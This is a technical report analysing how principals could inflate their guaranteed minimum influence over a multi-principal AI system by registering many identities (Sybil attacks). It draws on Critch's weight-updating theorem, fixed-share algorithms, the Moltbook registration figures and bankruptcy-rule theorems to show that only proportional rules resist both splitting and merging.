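# Sybil attacks on guaranteed minimum influence in AI systems that serve many principals

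## Several principals, shifting weights and guaranteed minimums

An AI system can act for several parties at once. A couple may share a household robot, and a group of companies or states may jointly own a far more powerful system. A principal is any person or organisation whose interests the system should serve. Where principals want different things, the designers need a rule for how far the system favours each of them. The rule is usually a set of weights that sum to 1, where each principal's weight is its share of influence over the system's decisions. A floor is a guaranteed minimum weight, meant to keep any principal's interests from dropping out of the decisions, however the other weights move.

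An AI system that guarantees each principal a minimum influence works from a register of accounts, or identities, and one principal may hold several of them. If every identity carries a guaranteed minimum, a principal who opens more accounts collects more minimums. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack and have studied it mainly in peer-to-peer networks and blockchains. Very little has appeared on AI systems that guarantee influence to many principals, so most of the useful results come from other settings and need care when applied to this one.

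### Why the weights move

The simplest design gives the system a single objective, the weighted sum of its principals' utilities. With two principals, the system maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where each U is a number expressing how good an outcome is for one principal and each w is that principal's weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this design when the principals share the same beliefs about what each action would lead to. Every Pareto-optimal policy, one that can't be made better for one principal without making it worse for another, then maximises such a sum with fixed weights.

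Principals often have different beliefs, and an AI that gives them fixed weights then misses policies that every one of them would prefer. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved this first, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gave a more compact version. Both papers use the example of a robot that serves Alice and Bob and can give a whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of looking red and a 10% chance of looking green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

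Another policy gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from cutting the cake. No fixed pair of weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake. Outside that range, it gives one person the whole cake whatever the colour.

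What does produce it is a pair of weights that respond to evidence. According to the theorem, a Pareto-optimal system does two things. It judges each option for a principal by that principal's own model of the world, and it multiplies the principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs had given to everything the system has since observed. After observations o₁ to oₜ, principal j therefore counts with

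weight of j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(o₁ … oₜ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all principals),

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that j assigned to those observations, given the actions the system took. The division only makes the weights sum to 1 and has no effect on which action comes out best. Critch stated the result for two principals, and it extends to any number.

In the proof, every policy yields a pair of expected utilities, one by Alice's reckoning and one by Bob's. Because the system may also choose between policies at random, the achievable pairs form a convex region, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. Critch treats the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin that decides whether the world follows Alice's model and only her utility counts, or Bob's model and utility apply instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when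 it is optimal for this gamble under some choice of odds. Anyone facing the gamble would use new evidence to infer how the coin had landed, and updating the odds by Bayes' rule is the multiplication described above.

Critch describes the outcome as bet-settling. Alice and Bob each accept the arrangement in advance because each expects to win, though they cannot both be right.

### How a weight collapses

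Both papers work the example for a single cake, but repeating it shows the rule's long-run effect. Suppose the robot meets a new cake every day, Alice and Bob start with equal weights and never revise their opinions, and every cake turns out red. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine. If Alice had put the chance of red at 60% and Bob at 40%, the factor would be 1.5, and the same shift would happen more slowly. The figures below come from applying the theorem's formula to these two cases.

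| Red cakes seen | Bob's weight, 90% against 10% | Bob's weight, 60% against 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.000017 | 0.12 |
| 10 | below one in a billion | 0.017 |
| 20 | effectively zero | 0.0003 |

In principle Bob can recover, since each green cake reverses the effect of one red one, but after ten red cakes he needs ten green ones to get back to where he began. If he had assigned red cakes zero probability, the first one would have multiplied his weight by zero, and no later evidence could have restored it.

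A principal can be mistaken without its weight collapsing. Suppose Bob had allowed from the outset a 10% chance that Alice was right about the cakes. Over any run of cakes, his beliefs would give the observations at least a tenth of the probability that hers did, so his weight could never fall below 1/11, about 0.09. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, state the same bound for a forecaster who averages over several experts. The danger is therefore greatest for principals whose beliefs almost rule out what actually happens.

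There are reasons to be wary of the collapse, even though Bob took the bet and it was a good one by his own lights. Critch wrote that Pareto optimality is not enough, since a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. The problems he left open include what each side could get by walking away and the incentive to misstate one's beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them, which is a demanding assumption for two people and even more so for thousands. Critch and Russell add that contracts of this kind help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have come due. A principal whose weight has shrunk to one in a billion has little reason to do so.

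### Putting a floor under the weights

Neither paper proposes a floor, but a ready-made tool exists in a neighbouring field. The algebra of Critch's rule is the same as that of a standard method for combining forecasters, which gives more weight to whichever forecaster has predicted best so far. That method has a known weakness when different forecasters are better in different periods, because one who did badly early on has almost no weight left when their turn comes. Koolen and de Rooij credit Herbster and Warmuth with a remedy, the fixed-share algorithm. Applied to principals, which is a transfer from forecasting and not an established result about AI systems, one form of the update reads

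new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α × v.

Here the updated weight is the result of Critch's multiplication after the latest observation, α is a number between 0 and 1, and v is a list of the parties' shares, which sum to 1. After each observation, the system redistributes a fraction α of the total weight according to v. Since the updated weight cannot be negative, a party with share vⱼ always has a weight of at least α × vⱼ.

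In the earlier 90% against 10% case, setting α = 0.1 and splitting v evenly gives Bob a guaranteed minimum of 0.05. His weight now falls from 0.5 to 0.14 after one red cake and 0.066 after two, and settles near 0.056 as red cakes continue. Two green cakes after that raise it to about 0.80.

A minimum weight doesn't guarantee Bob any cake. With a weight of 0.056 he still gets none, because the robot gives the whole cake to anyone whose weight exceeds two thirds. The minimum helps him in decisions where he has much at stake and Alice has little. After five red cakes, he prevails whenever his gain is more than about 17 times her loss, whereas without the minimum the ratio would have to be about 59,000.

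A floor can also prevent a bet that both principals want, as in the single-cake example. Suppose the system applies the floor after seeing the cake and before cutting it. With α = 0.1, a red cake leaves Alice with a weight of 0.86, the robot still gives her everything, and both principals still expect 27 beforehand. With α = 0.6, her weight is 0.66, just under the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. The robot then cuts the cake whatever its colour, and each principal expects 20. The theorem doesn't determine how many lost bets a given amount of protection is worth, so the principals have to settle that.

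It is unclear whether any deployed AI system uses an explicit floor of this kind, and no confirmed example is at hand. The papers by Critch and by Critch and Russell are mathematical and don't describe products, so the absence of floors in them isn't evidence that nobody has built one. For now, the floor is best treated as a design that someone might adopt.

Anyone adopting it would have to choose v, which the update rule does not constrain. For example, a system with α still at 0.1 might manage energy use in a block of flats for ten tenants and a property company that paid for nine tenths of the equipment.

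- If v is even over registered identities and everyone has one account, the company's guaranteed weight is about 0.009.
- If v is even over verified persons, the company as such gets nothing, although a human owner might qualify.
- If v is even over two groups, tenants and owners, the company gets 0.05.
- If v follows stake, meaning a measurable quantity that a principal brings or has at risk, the company gets 0.09 for its share of the money.

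The total guaranteed is 0.1 in every case, but what the minimum is attached to determines who receives it and what a principal would have to do to receive more. The central question about Sybil attacks on guaranteed minimums is therefore what to attach them to.

When v is spread evenly over identities, the result is a fixed-pool floor, which divides a set share of all weight equally among them. A fixed-amount floor instead gives each identity the same set weight, so the total guaranteed weight grows with the number of registered identities. Under both floors, a principal gains by holding more than one identity, though the size of the gain differs.

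### Principals and the identities they hold

The term Sybil attack goes back to a 2002 paper by John Douceur. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, summarises Douceur's mechanism as the fabrication of multiple pseudonymous identities, which lets one party pass for many. For guaranteed minimums, the relevant case is one principal posing as several to gain influence.

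Reasoning about Sybil attacks requires separating identities from the principals who own them. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025), a study of markets where participants trade bundles of goods, uses a set of identities, a set of principals, and a map that assigns each identity to exactly one owner. An identity is a Sybil if its owner controls at least one other. As soon as a principal opens a second account, the first therefore becomes a Sybil too. This is slightly odd but reasonable, since nothing in the register marks one of the two as the real one.

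The system can see the list of identities but not which principal holds each one, and fairness depends on who holds them. Nag proves, for his markets, that an allocation can pass a test of fairness between identities but fail the same test when each principal's identities are counted together. Likewise, equal minimums for identities are equal minimums for principals only if every principal holds the same number of identities.

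A principal can become several in three ways:

- It can invent accounts with nobody behind them, which costs little more than the effort of registration.
- It can really divide, as a firm does when it registers each of its subsidiaries.
- It can recruit other people who hold accounts in their own names and act on its instructions.

Invented accounts are easy to map to the principal behind them, but subsidiaries and recruited people are much harder. A subsidiary may have its own managers and creditors, and a recruited person has interests of their own that the system perhaps ought to serve. Reid and colleagues compare recruitment to online shopping, where sellers pay teams of people to leave fabricated reviews. Every reviewer is real, so a check that each account belongs to a distinct person would let them all through.

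### The Moltbook count

Identities can far outnumber principals. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, where researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by the security company Wiz, whose researchers found the site's database open to anyone and alerted its maintainer on 31 January. The database listed an average of 88 registered agents per owner. Nothing limited the rate of registration, so a simple loop in a script could create millions of agents.

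An owner in that database was an account, not a verified person, so the number of people could be lower still. One man may also account for much of the gap between agents and owners. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register 1 million users, while The Daily Wire put his registrations at about 500,000. If the 1.5 million agents include his registrations, the other owners averaged between 29 and 59 agents each.

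Later counts of active agents are far lower than the 1.5 million registered. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected Moltbook data over 40 days to 9 March and found 120,811 agents that had written posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 unique agents up to 29 March. The registration process may explain some of the gap. Creating an agent took a single unauthenticated request, and a human confirmed it by email and a post on X only afterwards, so the register could fill with agents that nobody ever claimed. Confirmation also did not guarantee a separate person behind each agent. Moltbook allowed each human one agent, but The Decoder reports that researchers who opened several accounts found this rule trivial to bypass.

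Moltbook had no floors, and Zerhoudi and colleagues note that it offered no reward or token for taking part. The episode is therefore evidence of how easily identities can be created, but little evidence of how many a principal would create if each one brought guaranteed influence. The best evidence of that ease is the part of the count that is in doubt. According to the two press accounts, one person with a script held between a third and two thirds of the register within days of its opening. If every identity had been guaranteed an equal minimum, he would have received the same fraction of the guaranteed weight.

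## How much influence a principal gains by splitting

The influence a principal gains from holding a large fraction of the guaranteed weight depends on how much of the total weight is guaranteed, and on whether that amount grows as identities are added. The ten-principal example used throughout this section, including all its figures, is this report's own calculation.

### Ten principals, two floors

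Ten principals each have a base weight of 0.1 and one identity. The fixed-pool floor takes up 0.2 of all weight, and the base weights shrink to make room:

weight = 0.8 × base weight + 0.2 × (own identities ÷ all identities).

Under the fixed-amount floor, every identity receives 0.02 and the principals share the remainder in proportion to base weight:

weight = 0.02 × own identities + (1 − 0.02 × all identities) × base weight.

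Either way, every principal starts at 0.10, with 0.08 from base weight and 0.02 from the floor. Opening more accounts divides a principal's base weight among them without increasing the total, so any gain from splitting comes only from the floor.

Now one principal opens ten more accounts and holds 11 of 20 identities. Under the pool, it gets 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.19. Under the fixed amount, it gets 0.22 from its floors and 0.06 from what is left, for a total of 0.28.

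| Identities held by the splitter | Splitter, fixed pool | Each other principal, fixed pool | Splitter, fixed amount | Each other principal, fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.172 | 0.092 |
| 11 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.280 | 0.080 |
| 41 | 0.244 | 0.084 | 0.820 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.082 | no weight left | no weight left |

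The second identity adds almost the same influence under both floors. The eleventh adds less than 0.005 under the pool but still adds 0.018 under the fixed amount.

The pool looks better on these numbers, but it gives less protection to the principals who most need a floor. Under the fixed amount, a principal whose base weight has collapsed to almost nothing keeps its 0.02 however many accounts the splitter opens, and the splitter's gain comes from the principals with healthy base weights. Under the pool, that principal's guaranteed weight drops to 0.01 with 20 identities in the register and to 0.004 with 50. The forecasting algorithms behind this kind of floor dilute the guarantee in the same way. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) states the guarantee as α/n for each of n forecasters, and *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*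 (2011) divides the shared fraction by the current number of forecasters, which grows as new ones arrive.

### The limits in general form

Let b be the splitter's base weight, k the number of identities it holds and m the number everyone else holds. With a pool of size F, its weight is

(1 − F) × b + F × k/(k + m).

The last fraction approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it, so the weight stays below (1 − F) × b + F, which is 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 in the example. The gain over holding one identity is always less than F × m/(m + 1), or 0.18 in the example. This limit doesn't depend on b, so a principal with hardly any base weight can gain as much as one with a large base weight.

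*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a principal needs τN/(1 − τ) identities, rounded up, to hold a fraction τ of a register with N honest identities. Against nine honest identities, a principal needs 9 identities to take half the pool and 81 to take nine tenths of it. A designer can also work backwards from the worst case to limit the pool's size. If no principal with a base weight of 0.1 should ever hold a majority, the pool must be no larger than 4/9 of all weight.

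With a fixed amount f per identity, the weight is

b × (1 − m × f) + k × f × (1 − b).

The splitter's weight grows linearly with k. Each additional identity gives the splitter another floor of 0.02 but reduces what it receives from the remainder by 0.002, for a net gain of 0.018. This growth continues until the floors use up all the weight, which happens when the register holds 1/f identities. The splitter then holds 1/f − m of them and has a weight of 1 − m × f. In the example, the splitter's weight passes one half with its 24th identity and reaches 0.82 when the register fills at 50 identities, 41 of which belong to the splitter.

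A smaller floor raises this limit. With a floor of 0.001 per identity, the splitter could reach an influence of 0.991, but it would need 991 accounts.

The rule leaves designers to choose what happens at the fifty-first registration. The system could close the register, which would shut out real newcomers along with false ones. It could also shrink every floor to fit, but that would turn the fixed amount into a pool containing all the weight and raise the limit on the splitter's influence to 1.

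### What a lone splitter would buy

So far, identities have been free. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study a mechanism that divides a reward R among players in proportion to the number of identities each reports. A player with x identities, facing y others, receives Rx/(x + y) − cx, where c is the cost of an identity. If c is zero, each additional identity raises the payoff, so there is no best number. In their numerical example, R is 10, c is 0.1 and the others hold 3 identities, and going from one identity to two raises the payoff from 2.4 to 3.8. Extending their calculation shows that the payoff peaks at about 6.8, with 14 identities.

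The fixed-pool floor has the same form if R stands for the value of the whole pool of weight to the principal. This applies a result about money to weight and assumes that twice the weight is worth twice as much, which is only roughly true. For example, the cake-cutting robot's decision stayed the same through large changes in weight and then reversed at a threshold.

The best number of identities is the point where one more stops paying for itself. An additional identity raises the splitter's income at a rate of Rm/(k + m)², and setting that equal to c gives

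k = √(Rm/c) − m.

If an identity costs 1% of the pool's value, the splitter in the example should hold √900 − 9 = 21 identities. It then has 70% of the pool and a weight of 0.22. The 20 extra identities cost it 20% of the pool's value and bring in another 60%.

Splitting is unprofitable once an identity costs more than 8.2% of the pool's value, because the second identity then brings in less than it costs. An honest principal's floor is worth 10% of the pool, so an entry fee high enough to deter splitting would take most of the floor's value, which weakens the case for entry fees as a defence.

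Under the fixed amount, each added identity gains the splitter 0.018 of weight at the same price, so it buys all 40 available identities if that price is less than the weight is worth, and none otherwise. At the price used above, equal to 0.002 of weight, the splitter pays the equivalent of 0.08 and gains 0.72. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) proves a similar result for markets where buyers can cut their bills by spreading a purchase over several accounts. A rational buyer in those markets creates either no false identities or an unlimited number.

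These calculations assume the price of an identity is known, but designers tend to overestimate it. Maleki and colleagues note that a phone number, a network address or a device can often support several accounts. Using prices that an earlier study collected for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014, they compare a verification code, which cost 14 cents and served one account, with a bulk SIM card, which cost 14 to 42 cents and could serve at least five. A defender who assumes one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The prices are old and the ratio may have changed, but sharing a number among several accounts still lowers the cost of each. In the ten-principal example, if an identity costs a quarter of what the designer believed, the splitter's best number of identities rises from 21 to 51 and its weight from 0.22 to 0.25. Once a SIM card has been bought,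 each further account it can support costs only about half a cent in Maleki and colleagues' figures, for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA.

### When everyone splits

The other nine principals won't necessarily stand still. Suppose all ten value the pool equally, pay the same price per identity and can see what the rest are doing. Each now applies the same condition, with m equal to nine times its own holding. In general, n equal principals each settle on

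R(n − 1)/(c × n²) identities.

If each identity costs 1% of the pool's value, the formula gives 9 identities per principal and 90 in total. Each principal still has a tenth of the identities and a weight of 0.10. Together they have spent 90% of the pool's value, including the ten original registrations, so each has a net gain of 1% of that value, compared with 9% when everyone held one account. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that when the formula doesn't give a whole number, the players randomise between the two nearest, and their combined net gain shrinks to the order of R/n.

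Cheaper identities don't reduce total spending, because at a tenth of the price each principal buys 90 instead of 9. The fraction spent rises with the number of principals, n. It is (n − 1)/n, or 99% for a hundred principals. Whether this spending is wasted depends on who receives it. The principals lose whatever they pay to SIM-card sellers, but the system could in principle return any fee it collects to them.

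Staying honest does not protect a principal. If nine principals hold 9 accounts each and the tenth keeps to one, the tenth's guaranteed weight is 0.0024 instead of 0.02. Early on, one principal's splitting also encourages others to split. If the first splitter has 21 accounts and the rest have one each, the next principal does best with 25. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies networks where users pay one another in an internal currency, finds that a lone splitter's gains diminish quickly, so modest costs may deter typical users, but that splitting is self-reinforcing. In the pool example, the reinforcement stops once a principal's rivals hold more than 25 accounts between them. Beyond that point, the principal does best with fewer accounts as its rivals add more, which is why the ten end up at 9 each.

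Economists call this kind of game a Tullock contest. In the basic version, which *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) traces to two papers by Gordon Tullock, each player's share of the reward equals its share of the total spending. In *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026) design a contest of this type for buying computing work and show that it is Sybil-proof, meaning that a player using several bids could always do at least as well with one. In the basic game, this is because a player who splits its spending between two names gets the same total share as it would by spending the same amount under one.

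At a constant price per identity, dividing a pool by identities gives the same result as dividing it by money spent. Splitting an expenditure gains nothing only because the guarantee is already for sale, and equal principals receive equal shares only because they are willing to spend equally. Suppose one of the ten principals values influence twice as much as the others, or can get identities at half the price by sharing phone numbers. In equilibrium it holds 50 identities and the others hold 5 each. It receives 53% of the pool and the others about 5% each, which reduces their minimum from 0.02 to 0.011. *One Node, Two Roles* also mentions a variant with a fixed reward and an entry fee, in which a higher fee leaves fewer entrants and so works against a guarantee meant to reach everyone.

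With a fixed-amount floor, principals instead race to register identities. If all ten register at the same speed, each gets 5 of the 50 places and again has a weight of 0.10, but the floors hold all the weight. The base weights then have no effect, so the system can no longer shift influence in response to evidence, and principals can't make the bets that Critch showed they would want. If one principal has a faster registration script, it takes 41 places.

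### A floor renewed every round

The limit of 0.28 assumes that the system keeps a separate record of base weights and applies the floor on top. The fixed-share update described earlier instead carries the topped-up weights into the next round and tops them up again.

Suppose the splitter holds 11 of 20 identities, the system redistributes a fraction α = 0.2 of the total weight equally among all 20 each round, and all principals predict equally well, so evidence doesn't change their weights. The splitter's weight each round is 0.8 times its previous weight plus 0.11. Starting at 0.10, it rises to 0.19, 0.26 and 0.32 in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 0.55, the splitter's share of the identities. This limit doesn't depend on the original base weights. A smaller α slows the rise but doesn't change the limit.

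Keeping a record of base weights that the floor never changes restores the limit, but makes recovery slow. Bob's recorded weight would collapse as it did without a floor, and he would have only the guaranteed minimum until green cakes had offset most of the red ones.

Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, study another kind of floor that avoids the drift. It raises only the forecasters below the minimum, lifting them exactly to it, and scales the others down proportionally to offset the increase. With a minimum of 0.02 per identity, a principal with a weight of 0.1 gains nothing by splitting into up to five equal identities, because each would have at least 0.02 without the floor. Splitting into eleven raises its total weight to 0.22, compared with 0.28 under the fixed-amount formula. This kind of floor seems considerably harder to exploit,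 at least while a principal's identities all make the same predictions.

### Hedging beliefs across identities

A principal's identities need not agree with one another. Without a floor, disagreement gains nothing. Suppose a principal divides its weight w equally between two identities with beliefs P₁ and P₂. After observations o, before rescaling, the two together hold

½w × P₁(o) + ½w × P₂(o) = w × [½P₁(o) + ½P₂(o)].

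The right-hand side is the weight of one identity that holds a half-and-half mixture of the two beliefs. If both identities have the same utility function, the system also chooses the same actions as it would for that single identity, since it adds up the same expected utilities. Critch and Russell's proof also relies on interpreting weights as probabilities. Koolen and de Rooij note that fixed share becomes an ordinary Bayesian mixture when the shared fraction is zero.

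A similar problem arises in betting mechanisms. In *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) say that such a mechanism should not let players who report the same belief change their profits by merging accounts or creating false ones. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) argues that a player who divides one wager between two identities with different predictions could always merge the identities without lowering the payoff.

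A hard minimum breaks the equivalence. In the ten-principal example, with a minimum of 0.02 per identity, nine principals think the daily cake is equally likely to be red or green. The tenth agrees, but registers twice and gives each identity a weight of 0.05. The first identity claims to be 90% sure of red and the second 90% sure of green. If the cake is red, the update moves their weights to 0.09 and 0.01, which still sum to 0.10. The minimum then raises the second identity to 0.02, and all the others, including the first, lose about 1% of their weight to offset this. The principal ends with a total of 0.109. It would end with the same total if the cake were green, so it gains weight without knowing anything about the cake's color.

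A principal gains more when its identities make bolder claims. Suppose it has k identities, and each stakes everything on a different one of k equally likely outcomes, about which the other principals have no better information. One identity wins and keeps the principal's whole 0.1, less its contribution to the floors, and the system raises each of the other k − 1 from zero to 0.02. The total is 0.1 + 0.018 × (k − 1), the same as the fixed-amount line in the table. Eleven opposed identities get 0.28, so hedging this way removes the hard minimum's whole advantage over the simpler rule.

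Under fixed share, giving identities opposed beliefs gains a principal nothing beyond what it gains from having more accounts. Every identity receives the same top-up whether it won or lost, and identities that all reported the principal's combined forecast each round would hold the same total as identities with opposed beliefs. Splitting still increases the principal's influence at the rate already calculated, because two losing identities collect two top-ups where one would have collected one.

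Hedging has a downside when the professed beliefs matter to a decision. The system uses each identity's beliefs to judge what is good for it, so an identity that pretends to be sure of something false will push for the wrong actions. A careful hedger would therefore give its identities different beliefs only about facts that affect nobody's choices. In Critch and Russell's example of a bet, two people wager $100 on such a fact, whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959.

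## Proofs that a floor for every new identity rewards splitting

The ten-principal example used two particular formulas for the floor, but no formula that guarantees each identity a fixed amount can remove the gain from splitting. Suppose every identity receives a weight of at least f, however small its stake. A principal with k identities then holds at least k × f, so it gains from splitting once k × f exceeds what it would have received under one name. If f is 0.02 and the single allocation is 0.10, six identities are certain to be enough, because they receive at least 0.12 in total whatever the rest of the formula looks like.

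The only limit on splitting is that the register holds at most 1/f identities (assuming 1/f is a whole number). As in the fixed-amount example, a splitter that takes every remaining place gets all the influence except the other parties' floors, so splitting benefits any principal that had less than that before.

This argument does not apply to a fixed pool, because each identity's guarantee shrinks as the register grows, but a second argument does. Suppose at least two principals are on the register when an identity with no stake appears, and the rule gives it a weight of x. Any of the principals might own it, and the system cannot tell which. To ensure that none of them gains by registering it, the rule would have to take at least x from each. But the new identity receives only x, so the existing principals lose only x in total, and they cannot each lose x unless x is zero.

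In the ten-principal example, an eleventh identity with no stake receives 0.018 from the pool. Each of the ten principals loses 0.0018, so whichever of them owns the new identity gains a net 0.016. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, use this addition for rules under which neither splitting nor merging changes anyone's total. It also works for splitting alone, provided the rule always distributes the same total.

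### Why resistance to both splitting and merging leads to proportional shares

Economists usually study this problem through bankruptcy. A failed firm's remaining assets (the estate) are worth less than it owes, and a rule divides them among creditors according to their claims. Creditors can sometimes split or combine their claims. De Frutos (1999) points out in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that a bank could transfer part of its claim to subsidiaries, and a married couple could present themselves as one creditor.

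The theorems are about money, but they also apply to weights because their proofs use only the arithmetic of dividing a fixed total. In an AI system, the estate corresponds to the total weight, and a claim corresponds to a principal's stake, which the principal can split among identities but cannot increase by splitting. The theorems offer no protection if a principal can create stake as easily as it creates accounts.

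Suppose a rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof, all stakes add up to 100, and one principal has a stake of 30.

1. If everyone else merges into a single identity with a stake of 70, their combined weight stays the same, and so does the principal's. Its weight therefore depends only on its own stake and the total. Call it g(30).
2. If the principal divides its stake into 10 and 20, its total again stays the same, so g(30) = g(10) + g(20). The same holds for any other division.
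3. If all the parties divide their stakes into identities of 1, there are 100 equal identities with a weight of 0.01 each. The principal owns 30 of them, so g(30) = 0.30.

Repeating the argument with smaller units shows that weight is proportional to stake for any fraction of the total. A stake that isn't an exact fraction lies between two fractions that can be arbitrarily close, and since a larger stake never receives less weight, its weight must be proportional too. A floor fails at the second step. If an identity with no stake received a positive weight g(0), then dividing 30 into 30 and 0 would require g(30) = g(30) + g(0).

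De Frutos proves that the proportional rule is the only bankruptcy rule that resists both kinds of manipulation. The theorem assumes that the rule pays out the whole estate, that no award is negative, and that any finite number of creditors can appear. An earlier theorem by O'Neill also required that the rule treat equal claims equally, that it satisfy some form of continuity, and that creditors with no claim not affect the others' awards. De Frutos shows that all three requirements follow from resistance to manipulation. For example, a rule that gives everything to the lowest-numbered creditor treats equal claims unequally, and creditor 3 can manipulate it by moving part of its claim to a new creditor numbered 1.

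Ju and colleagues reach the same conclusion even when the rule only has to withstand one party splitting into two or two merging into one, and there are as few as three possible identities. They also cover stakes with several components, such as money, computing power and data. The rule then assigns each component a share of the total influence and divides that share in proportion to how much of the component each principal holds. The shares assigned to the components can depend only on the overall totals. If money counts for 0.5, computing power for 0.3 and data for 0.2, a principal with a tenth of the money, no computing power and half the data receives 0.05 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.15, and a principal with none of the three receives nothing.

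Blockchain researchers arrived at the proportional rule from a different problem. In Bitcoin, participants called miners compete to add the next block of transactions by making huge numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the winner collects a reward. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, treat the expected reward as something a rule divides according to each miner's rate of guessing. They prove that the proportional rule is the only one with all of these properties:

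- No miner's expected reward is negative.
- The rule pays out the whole reward.
- A miner's name makes no difference.
- No miner gains by splitting its computing power among several accounts.
- If a group merges and shares the proceeds in proportion to computing power, at least one member does no better than before.

Their proof compares each large miner with a group of miners with one unit of computing power each. If the large miner received more than its proportional share, the small miners would gain by merging into one large miner. If it received less, it would gain by splitting into small ones.

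Chen and colleagues first assume that miners care only about their average reward. If miners instead dislike risk, and a lottery gives the whole reward to one of them, no rule that ever pays anything can resist both splitting and merging, because miners will pool their resources to smooth their income. This problem disappears if the rule divides the reward instead of the chance of winning it. An AI system that follows a weighted combination of its principals' interests is closer to dividing the reward. One that picked a single principal at random for each decision would give principals who dislike risk a reason to merge.

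### Rules that resist only one kind of manipulation

A designer worried about Sybil attacks may not mind if principals merge. Chen and colleagues give two simple rules that each resist only one of these behaviors. Paying miners in proportion to the squares of their computing power resists splitting but rewards merging, and paying in proportion to the square roots does the reverse. The table applies both rules, along with the fixed-pool floor of 0.2, to ten principals with equal stakes. Its figures are newly calculated.

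| Rule | One principal splits into ten equal identities (0.100 before) | Five principals merge into one (0.500 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stake | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Proportional to squares | 0.011 | 0.833 |
| Proportional to square roots | 0.260 | 0.309 |
| Fixed-pool floor | 0.185 | 0.433 |

The floor rewards splitting, as the square-root rule does, but more mildly. Weighting principals by the square of their stakes removes this reward but reduces the influence of the people a floor is meant to protect. If nine principals have stakes of 11 and the tenth has a stake of 1, the tenth receives 0.01 of the total influence under the proportional rule and about 0.0009 under squares.

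This result extends beyond squaring. De Frutos also studies rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and are consistent, meaning that if some creditors leave with their awards, reapplying the rule to the rest leaves their awards unchanged. Such a rule resists splitting exactly when its awards are convex in the claims, so that each additional unit of claim brings at least as much as the one before. It resists merging exactly when its awards are concave, so that each additional unit brings no more than the one before. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, characterises both classes under the same three conditions, considering only manipulations that involve two claims at a time.

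If a convex rule pays nothing on a claim of zero, larger claims receive at least as much per unit as smaller ones. The smallest creditor therefore never receives more than its proportional share, but a floor is meant to give small parties more than that. For the same reason, voting power in a token vote that resists splitting must grow at least in proportion to holdings.

Constrained equal awards, a well-known rule at the other extreme, pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. If the estate is 100 and the claims are 20 and 180, the smaller creditor receives its full 20 and the larger one receives 80. If the larger creditor splits into nine creditors with claims of 20 each, there are ten equal claims and each receives 10. The splitter's total rises from 80 to 90, and the smaller creditor's payment falls from 20 to 10.

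A proportional division would have given the smaller creditor 10 and the larger 90, so splitting into nine identities only removes the rule's protection of the smaller creditor. With eighteen claims of 10, the splitter gets more than its proportional share, collecting 94.7 and leaving the other creditor 5.3. Splitting into two, three or four equal parts gains nothing, because the smaller creditor still receives its full 20.

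Under constrained equal awards, an identity with no claim receives nothing, so an AI system that followed this rule would refuse a minimum to empty accounts. This stops the crudest attack, but the larger creditor can still split the stake it already has across several identities, each large enough to qualify.

The opposite rule, constrained equal losses, makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody can lose more than their claim. In the same example, the smaller creditor loses its whole 20 and the larger one loses 80, so they receive 0 and 100. This rule resists splitting, but it is useless for protecting a weak principal. Under some rules, whether splitting pays depends on the amount available. For example, the Talmud rule, which de Frutos takes from work by Aumann and Maschler, rewards splitting when the estate is less than half the total claims and merging when it is more than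 half.

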